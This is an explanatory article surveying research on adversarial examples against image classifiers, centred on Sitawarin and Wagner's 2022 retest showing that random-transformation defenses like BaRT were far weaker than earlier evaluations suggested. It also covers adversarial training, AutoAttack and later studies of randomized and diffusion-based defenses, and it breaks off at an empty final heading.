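# David Wagner and Chawin Sitawarin's research on random transformations and part-based models as defenses against adversarial examples

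## Adversarial examples and how defenses against them are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. Much of the research concerns images. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may label it a ship after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for most people to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection among the security-critical uses of such classifiers.

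David Wagner, a professor of computer security at UC Berkeley, and Chawin Sitawarin worked together there on two papers about protecting image classifiers, both with Sitawarin as first author. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner retested defenses that randomly transform each image before classifying it, and concluded that earlier tests had made them look far stronger than they are. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Sitawarin, Pongmala, Wagner and two others proposed a classifier that first divides an object into parts and then names the object from the parts alone. They report that it is more accurate and harder to fool than a standard network of similar size.

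### The attacker's problem

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The model has a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes this loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\ y)$$

The condition under the "max" means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Color values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes that is the field's main benchmark. Researchers use the budget as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, largely because it is easy to compute with.

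Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An ordinary network can have high clean accuracy but no adversarial accuracy. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models, lists an undefended one with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% adversarial accuracy at 8/255. Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defense.

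No formula gives the attacker the best $\delta$, so attackers search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats:

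$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

"Proj" denotes the pulling-back step. To test how well this search works, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The end points lay far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is plausible for a network with informative gradients, but many defended networks turned out to lack them.

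### Adversarial training and its price

If PGD can find adversarial examples, a developer can train on them. This is adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems, with the attacker's inside the developer's:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In practice, for each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network and updates the weights on the attacked images. This is slow because, with the customary ten PGD steps, one round of training takes nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Mądry and colleagues got 46% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training this way, which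 was high for 2017.

The method also lowers accuracy on clean data. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of why accuracy and robustness can conflict. Points lie on a line, and the correct label switches between two classes every $\epsilon$ units. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors on clean data, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker who can move points that far can change every prediction. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right only half the time, but its accuracy stays at 50% under attack, while the first classifier's falls to zero.

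Real images are not this perverse, but the example suggested a way to split the problem. Errors under attack are of two kinds: images that the model gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that sit too close to a boundary. Zhang and colleagues gave each kind its own term in the training loss and called the method TRADES. In the notation of later papers the loss is

$$L(x, y) + \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x),\ f(x^*)\big)$$

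where $x^*$ is the attacked image and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move between $x$ and $x^*$. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer under attack, whether or not that answer is right. Turning up $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for adversarial accuracy, so a developer can train the same network at several values and draw the whole curve. That makes TRADES useful for comparing two designs fairly, and Sitawarin and colleagues used it for this purpose in the part-based paper.

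### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

If a paper reports 60% adversarial accuracy, its attack failed on 60% of the test images. Some other change within the same budget might have worked on those images, so the reported figure is only an upper bound on the real one. A weak attack makes a weak defense look strong, and readers can't tell from the figure alone whether this has happened.

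In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks without mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense spoiled the gradient PGD needs to find adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves. Some defenses did this with a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others used randomness, so that each gradient reflected only one random draw. A third group ran so many computations in a row that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

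The paper gave a remedy for each. For steps without a useful gradient, it introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense but replaces any such step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step changes the image only slightly, the attacker can ignore it in the gradient calculation. BPDA's success depends on how well the substitute function approximates the real step, a weakness that became central to the 2022 retest.

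For randomness the three used expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye and others had introduced the year before. The attacker draws many random transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker knows which transformations are possible and how likely each one is, but not which ones the defense will pick. Averaging over the possible transformations helps the attacker find changes that work against most of them. For the third group, the attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to eliminate the long computation.

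With these tools, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defenses and partly broke the other. One of the six, which resized and padded each image at random, had come second in a 2017 competition. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. Adversarial training, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

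The paper also lists signs that a test may be flawed. One is that an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, when it could replace the whole image. These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them proves little. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to break a defense, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed."

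Researchers adopted adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no defense papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then used existing tools to circumvent all thirteen recent defenses they examined. Authors had often reused an attack designed for another defense without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also noted that adversarial training with a weak attack produces a model that resists only weak attacks.

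Still, researchers need a common test for defenses, and Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two improved versions of PGD with two existing attacks of other kinds, and the tester doesn't have to tune any settings. They ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all cases but one, measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models.

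AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds too. In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the second entry is MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to the first-place network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would be the record. A version of PGD that uses BPDA to get past the extra operation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without that operation. The survey in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack and still names MeanSparse as the most robust model. Another entry, from 2021, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers tried adversarial examples made for a related model. The standard version of AutoAttack also assumes that a model gives the same answer every time, so it is unreliable for defenses that use randomness. In slides for a 2022 workshop, Sitawarin and colleagues called such defenses "poorly understood" and said that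 reliable tools for measuring them were still lacking.

### Adversarial training in 2022 and now

By 2022 adversarial training was the one approach that had repeatedly survived this kind of scrutiny, but its progress seemed to be slowing. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list that has held up against later attacks rose from just under 66% to 66.6%. Developers had been enlarging their networks and adding training images, many of them computer-generated, but each addition helped less than the one before. In the part-based paper, Sitawarin and colleagues cite a finding that exponential growth in model size and training data yields only linear growth in robustness. Two leaderboard entries from 2021 give a rough idea of the rate. They use the same network design, one with 1 million generated images and the other with 100 million, and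 the second scores less than two points higher. Their training recipes also differ in other ways, so the gap may not reflect the extra images alone.

| CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 88.54% | 64.25% |
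| 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The other complaint was that the 2021 models were about six percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, in exchange for protection against attacks that might never happen. This led to interest in defenses that worked on a different principle. One candidate was randomizing the input, for which several papers had already reported impressive results. The part-based paper tested another approach, giving the network more information about each training image instead of more images.

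The stall ended in 2023 with the use of more generated images, this time of better quality. Diffusion models, the technique behind most current image generators, had improved, and training on 50 million of their images took the same network design past 70% and recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how network size, number of images and image quality each contribute, and used the results to plan the training run for their own model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that model as number one in June 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes training on diffusion-generated images as the state-of-the-art framework.

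So the pessimism of 2022 was somewhat premature, at least for CIFAR-10, but robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were 7.59 points less accurate on average. For 30 ImageNet models, with a perturbation limit half as large, the average gap was 8.52 points. The leading CIFAR-10 model does much better than the CIFAR-10 average, but it is still almost six points behind the best undefended model, which reaches 99.5%.

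This approach may not improve results much further. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers use. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. In a small study, they also showed people some of the attacked images and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. In about one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. Changes within the 8/255 limit are evidently not always invisible on images as small as CIFAR-10's, and some answers the leaderboard counts as errors are ones a human would also give.

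## The 2022 retest of random transformation defenses

Athalye and colleagues broke defenses that made simple random changes to an image, such as resizing and padding it. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, by Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), responded with BaRT, a defense that combines many more changes. For each image, BaRT picks up to ten transformations from a pool of 25, which includes added noise, color changes, JPEG compression and zooming. It applies them in random order with random settings, then passes the result to a network trained on images transformed in the same way. A formula in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives $25!/15!$, or about 12 trillion, possible sequences of ten transformations, before counting the settings. The BaRT team could defeat each transformation when it was used alone, but they hoped that no single small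 change to an image would fool the network under all the combinations.

Their headline result was a 24-fold gain in accuracy under attack. The figures are in NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article from the same team. Under attack, BaRT classified 36% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. The gain is so large in part because the 1.5% baseline is so low. An undefended network of the same design as the adversarially trained one scored 0.7%, so adversarial training provided almost no protection. BaRT also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 76% to 65%.

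The team attacked BaRT with PGD strengthened by EoT and BPDA, which was then the state of the art, and used almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX hardware. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) points out that the team did not run a black-box attack, one that works without the network's weights. Such an attack might have revealed a problem with the gradients.

Sitawarin and colleagues wrote down the general form of a random transformation (RT) defense. The network $f$ produces raw scores called logits, one per class, and the softmax function $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The defense makes $n$ random draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, applies each to a separate copy of the image, and averages the probabilities:

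$$g_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(f(t(x;\theta_i))\big)$$

Each draw determines which transformations to apply, their order and strength, and whether to skip any. The retest used 20 draws per image and chose the class with the highest average across them. BaRT takes a majority vote instead, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that voting lowered clean accuracy, while averaging the logits lowered adversarial accuracy.

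### How BPDA misled BaRT's evaluation

The BaRT team helped with implementation details but could not release its code or trained networks, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense. They trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it using 40 steps of PGD with EoT and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They varied only how the attack computed gradients through the transformations, and tested each version on the nearly complete BaRT and on a variant with only differentiable transformations.

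| Gradient through the transformations | BaRT, 26 transformations | BaRT, 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| BPDA, mostly with trained networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity (ignore the transformation) | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, BPDA elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The right-hand column is the cleaner test because every transformation there has an exact gradient, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA. Using BPDA anyway made the defense look 39 points more robust. In both columns, the attacker did better by ignoring the transformations than by training networks to imitate them.

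One reason is the design of the imitating network, which Sitawarin and colleagues copied from the BaRT team. It has six convolutional layers. In five of them, each output pixel depends only on a 5×5 window of pixels around the same position, which reaches two pixels in each direction. The other layer has a 3×3 window, which reaches one. Together the layers reach $5 \times 2 + 1 = 11$ pixels in each direction, but the images are 224 pixels wide. If a crop keeps the bottom-right quarter of an image and enlarges it to full size, the new top-left pixel comes from the center of the original, 112 pixels across and 112 down. No choice of weights lets the network use information from that far away, so it cannot reproduce the crop, and its gradient directs the attacker to the wrong pixels.

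The reasoning behind the method also has a gap, because functions that are close in value can have very different gradients. In the NVIDIA article, the BaRT team argued that if two functions nearly agree, one should expect their gradients to nearly agree too. But the functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, and their slopes can differ by 10. The trained networks weren't especially close in value either. Sitawarin and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which on a scale from 0 to 1 still permits a typical error of 0.1, more than the attacker's whole budget of about 0.06.

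Chaining the transformations causes two further problems. The BPDA networks were trained only on clean images, but during an attack every network after the first receives an image that earlier transformations have already altered. The gradient also passes through all ten in turn, so one bad approximation can spoil the whole estimate.

Sitawarin and colleagues therefore advise designers of RT defenses to use only differentiable transformations, at least until someone develops a reliable black-box attack or a better way to approximate gradients. Testers can then measure the defense more accurately, and developers can combine it with adversarial training. The table gives little reason to keep non-differentiable transformations as an obstacle to attackers, since the version with them scored slightly lower under the best attack than the version without them.

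### Tuning a stronger defense

BaRT's weakness might have come from poor settings, since its designers had not justified the ones they chose. So before developing a new attack, Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest RT defense they could. They started with 33 transformations, including 21 from BaRT, and replaced operations that have no useful gradient with smooth versions. Rounding, for example, became

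$$\mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3$$

which turns 2.3 into 2.027 instead of 2 and has a slope that an attacker can follow. The defense itself runs the smooth version, so there is no mismatch of the kind that BPDA creates.

Each transformation had either a strength or a probability of use to tune, giving up to 33 settings. Sitawarin and colleagues searched these settings with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next. Each trial involved training a network and attacking it, which took almost an hour on one graphics card. A full search of up to 160 trials took about two days on two cards. The final Imagenette defense draws 14 transformations at a time from a set of 18.

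To reduce computation, each trial used a fifth of the Imagenette training images, 200 test images and a weaker attack of 100 steps. This may have biased the search, because settings can score well against a short attack by making its gradients noisy, even if a longer attack would easily find adversarial examples. The gap between the old and new attacks' results on the finished defense is consistent with this.

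### The new attack

An attacker facing an RT defense never sees the true gradient, only an estimate from a handful of random draws. For well-behaved (smooth and convex) problems, the error of a gradient search after $T$ steps is of the order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely the estimates scatter. When the second term dominates, halving the scatter does as much good as taking four times as many steps. Neural networks aren't convex, so this is only a guide, but Sitawarin and colleagues designed their attack around it.

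They first changed the loss. EoT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, but the defense averages the probabilities and then decides. Suppose two draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and their average is 1.20. The average probability is 0.5, and its loss is 0.69. Under EoT, the loss is nine times as sensitive to the second probability as to the first, so the attacker works mainly on a draw where the classifier is already fooled. The loss of the average probability is equally sensitive to both. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) had already attacked the averaged probabilities in this way in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

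Sitawarin and colleagues went further and dropped the softmax, whose gradient can shrink to almost nothing. They averaged the logits and used a linear loss, the highest averaged logit among the wrong classes minus that of the correct class:

$$L = \max_{j \neq y} \bar{F}_j - \bar{F}_y, \qquad \bar{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t(x+\delta;\theta_i))$$

This no longer matches the defense's own decision rule, but it gave a stronger attack.

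The second change was the skip gradient method (SGM), which came from research on transferring adversarial examples between networks. It is relevant because each random draw in effect creates a slightly different network, and the attacker needs a change that works on unseen draws. The classifiers are residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $f_i(z)$ to its input $z$. Each block therefore contributes a factor of $1 + f_i'$ to the gradient. The 1 comes from the "skip connection" that carries the input past the correction. SGM replaces this factor with $1 + \gamma f_i'$, where $\gamma$ is below 1, so a larger share of the gradient comes through the skip connections. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) made adversarial examples on one residual network and tried them on a network of another design. SGM raised the success rate from 27% to 45%. Sitawarin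 and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5. They also tried three other transfer techniques, but only SGM helped in every setting.

These are the adversarial accuracies on the tuned Imagenette defense before the third change, with ten draws per step:

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoT | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
| Cross-entropy on averaged probabilities | 82.37% | 71.05% | 65.06% |
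| Linear loss on averaged logits | 80.67% | 66.11% | 58.26% |
| Linear loss with SGM | 80.10% | 63.75% | 51.68% |

At 50 steps the attacks give almost the same results. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the defense was excellent and that the choice of loss hardly mattered.

The third change was the optimizer. Ordinary PGD uses each gradient only once. Momentum instead keeps a running total, the velocity, and shrinks it by a constant factor before adding each new gradient, so random errors partly cancel. With a factor of 0.9, a steady gradient builds up to ten times its size, and with 0.99 to a hundred times. Higher factors are faster but tend to overshoot, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best factor depended on the dataset and the transformations. They therefore used AggMo, which *Aggregated Momentum* (Lucas, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced for training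 networks. AggMo keeps several velocities with different factors and moves by their average, so the velocities with lower factors damp the oscillations of those with higher factors. The attack used six velocities, but any number from four up worked about as well.

Each step of the attack makes ten random draws, averages their logits, and computes the gradient of the linear loss with SGM. It keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, updates the six velocities, and changes the image by their average while staying within the budget.

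### What the attack found

| Attack on the tuned RT defense | Imagenette (16/255) | CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EoT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| EoT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

On Imagenette, a defense that had seemed to withstand most attacks turned out to have almost no robustness. These figures are for the tuned defense, not BaRT. The paper's lowest figure for BaRT is 25.24%, from 40 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the new attack improved on EoT by only four points, and the defense appeared to keep some robustness.

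AutoAttack was the least effective attack on both datasets. It normally stops on an image after the first misclassification, but against a random defense that error may come from one unlucky draw. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted every image on which AutoAttack had fooled the defense at least once as an error, accuracy on Imagenette was 77.34%, still higher than under EoT. AutoAttack's mode for randomized models did worse than its standard mode. In the main comparison, the researchers made each adversarial image once, ran the defense on it ten times with new draws, and averaged the accuracy. An attacker who can resubmit an image until the defense makes a mistake would succeed more often than in these tests, but the researchers left that case out.

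The comparison with EoT somewhat overstates what the three changes achieved. The EoT baseline draws a separate selection and order of transformations for each of the ten copies of the image. All the other attacks on the tuned defense use the same selection and order for every copy within a step, then draw new ones for the next step. This makes the gradients more consistent, and by itself it lowers accuracy under EoT from 70.79% to 51.44%. About 19 of the 64 points between the old and new attacks therefore come from a choice that any user of EoT could adopt. Accuracy falls to 23% with AggMo but not the linear loss or SGM, and to 6% with all three. The linear loss and SGM without momentum lower it only to 51%, about the same as EoT with a fixed order. The paper gives no step count for the fixed-order run, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but AggMo seems to have contributed most.

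The evidence on variance supports the same conclusion. Among the six combinations of loss and transfer technique that Sitawarin and colleagues compared, the stronger attacks generally had less scattered gradients. Fixing the order lowered the variance of the gradient signs from 0.97 to 0.94. Because each sign is +1 or −1, a variance near 1 means that the draws barely agree, but even a slightly more consistent direction can add up over hundreds of steps. This measure cannot explain AggMo's contribution, however, because AggMo reduces noise by averaging over steps instead of over draws, which leaves the individual gradients unchanged.

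### Adding adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues used the stronger attack to train the RT defense on adversarial examples and called the result AdvRT. They compared AdvRT with ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, both applied to networks without random transformations.

| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
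| RT | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| AdvRT | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

In the abstract of the published paper, Sitawarin and colleagues describe AdvRT's improvement over the plain RT defense as "a large robustness gain," but in the abstract of an earlier workshop version with the same numbers, they called AdvRT "no more robust" than plain RT. AdvRT gains 11 points on CIFAR-10, which fits the first description, and two on Imagenette, which fits the second. They don't mention this difference in either abstract. AdvRT remains less robust than ordinary adversarial training on both datasets. The most damaging comparison for random transformations is with TRADES on Imagenette, which gives up less than two points of clean accuracy relative to the RT defense and keeps 33% accuracy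 under attack instead of 6%.

The likely cause is the number of steps the attack needs. Ten steps of PGD come close to the best known result against an ordinary network, but the new attack needs more than 1,000 steps against an RT defense before its results level off. Training used 50 steps, and attacks that short have little effect on the RT defense, so the network trained on weak examples. Sitawarin and colleagues thought that 1,000-step training might produce a robust model on Imagenette, but it required too much computation for them to try.

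### Limits of the retest

The rebuilt BaRT may differ from the original. Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the original code and weights, and they left out seam carving because of a patent, wavelet denoising because the published implementation was incomplete, and another denoising method because it was too slow. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which uses the original implementation, appeared a few months after the retest and still describes BaRT as one of the few defenses to hold up against tailored attacks. That remark explains why the study included BaRT, but it does not address the problem with BPDA, which the retest demonstrated on transformations with exact gradients available.

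Imagenette has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, which probably doesn't help the defense on ImageNet, because an attacker has far more wrong classes to aim for. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), who worked with full ImageNet in *DRIFT*, name BaRT among the defenses that collapse under adaptive attacks. The attack budget of 16/255 may matter more than the number of classes. It is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and an RT defense might keep more of its accuracy on large photographs against smaller changes.

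All the accuracies come from 1,000 test images. The paper's error margins, mostly around half a percentage point, cover the defense's randomness over repeated runs but not the choice of images. For an accuracy near 8%, that choice adds an uncertainty of almost two points either way, so AdvRT's two-point gain on Imagenette could be close to zero. The fall from 71% to 6% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

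The attack also takes a lot of computation. A thousand steps with ten draws each requires 10,000 passes through the network for one image, and Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand steps. The BaRT team had hoped that the computation required would discourage attackers, as it does in cryptography. But the burden falls most heavily on researchers, who must attack a thousand images to measure a defense and many more to train one, while an attacker may need to attack only one image.

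## What other studies found about randomness as a defense

Other randomized defenses are vulnerable too, and most take little computation to attack, although the strongest attack in the 2022 retest of BaRT needed more than 1,000 steps. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues retested five defenses that other researchers had broken with EoT. They attacked them without EoT, using a single random draw per step, and still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against the defense that resizes and pads images at random, ordinary PGD needed 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 30,000 for the earlier attack.

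They also ran a controlled test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a defense that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Every attack had a budget of 8/255 and could compute 50 gradients. The classifier was fooled every time, whether the attack took ten steps with five random draws each or fifty steps with one draw each. Many small steps average over the random draws, much as momentum does in the 2022 attack. EoT helped only when the randomness was strong. Against heavy random noise, with 1,000 gradient computations, attacks aiming for a particular wrong label succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one.

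### Why adding more randomness has not worked

Gao and colleagues argue that adding more randomness, as BaRT's designers did, is self-defeating. Heavy transformations make an ordinary network less accurate, so the developer has to train it on transformed images until it gives the same answer whatever the transformation, a property they call invariance. But once the transformation no longer affects the answer, it no longer hinders the attacker.

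They prove this for a toy problem. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defense adds a random number that averages 1, which pushes many inputs onto the wrong side. Retraining moves the boundary to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise. With an attack budget of 0.5 and added noise of variance 1, their formulas give these values:

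| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The middle column shows that the random shift does not increase the number of attacked inputs classified correctly at any stage, compared with no defense. The shift seems to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, because it causes many vulnerable inputs to be misclassified before the attack begins. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness of such defenses to the errors the defenses introduce.

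They found the same pattern on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's transformations. Training the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The attack's budget was 8/255, half the 2022 retest's, so the retest's large budget probably doesn't explain why the defense failed there. But the full BaRT uses more transformations. The argument also doesn't rule out that training on transformed images makes the network itself somewhat harder to fool, which might account for the 30% accuracy that the RT defense kept on CIFAR-10.

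### Attackers who can try again

All these tests assume an attacker who knows the network and the possible transformations but not the random choices the defense will make. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who may know much less but can submit the same image repeatedly. Sitawarin and colleagues left this attacker out of the 2022 retest, though they thought the scenario was perhaps more realistic in some settings.

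If a classifier is right about an image with probability $p$ on each independent try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.95$ and 20 tries, that is about 0.36. An attacker gains nothing by retrying against a classifier without randomness, because it repeats its first answer. The 0.36 figure assumes that the classifier is right 95% of the time on that particular image. A defense with 95% overall accuracy might always be right on 95% of images and always wrong on the rest, in which case retrying would not lower its accuracy.

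Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on their classifications. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and used the results to simulate repeated attempts. Even when each prediction combined 100 copies, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, dropping below that of a version that reused the same noise every time.

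Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker. They used DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fresh noise each time and 67% with the same noise every time. They concluded that most of the protection comes from the denoising.

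Another of their results casts doubt on both figures. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three did as well as fresh noise. But an attacker who knows the three patterns can compute a gradient for each and average them exactly, so their unpredictability should offer little protection. The attack, a version of PGD from AutoAttack, seems more likely to have performed poorly against any variation.

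### Diffusion-based defenses under stronger attacks

Later tests of DiffPure support that suspicion. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount that DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 and that two other groups later measured about 46%. In their own experiments, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7% when they fixed all the random numbers and let the attacker use them. On ImageNet, under an attack using BPDA with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

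In Liu and Wei's study, about a third of the measured robustness on CIFAR-10 remained without randomness, compared with three quarters in the 2023 study by Lucas and colleagues. The two studies may not have fixed the same sources of randomness. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, while Liu and Wei also fixed the noise that enters during denoising, so their lower figure is probably the better guide to what denoising alone achieves.

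Liu and Wei describe EoT as a transfer attack because the attacker optimizes against some random draws and the defense then uses another. Sitawarin and colleagues had seen their own problem in nearly the same way, so they borrowed a technique from research on transfer. In DiffPure, the changes Liu and Wei computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. EoT's changes had a correlation of 0.17 with those computed for the draw in use, still far from the ideal of 1.

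They attribute the gap between 71.9% and 23.7% to gradient masking, another term for obfuscated gradients. That explanation goes a little too far if the defender can keep the random draws secret. An attacker who can't predict the draw needs a single change to the image that works against most draws, and some images may have no such change. The 23.7% applies to an attacker who knows the random numbers, so the 46% from the earlier retests is the more relevant upper bound for one who doesn't.

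Some of the protection does survive, and Liu and Wei offer an explanation. With the noise fixed, DiffPure maps similar images to even more similar ones, shrinking their typical distance to their center from 1.0 to 0.24. The attacker's change shrinks too, so it is less likely to move the image across a decision boundary. In one test, DiffPure moved attacked images further from the originals, from about 1.1 units away to 3.6, although its designers had suggested that it restores the original picture.

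### Randomized defenses since 2024

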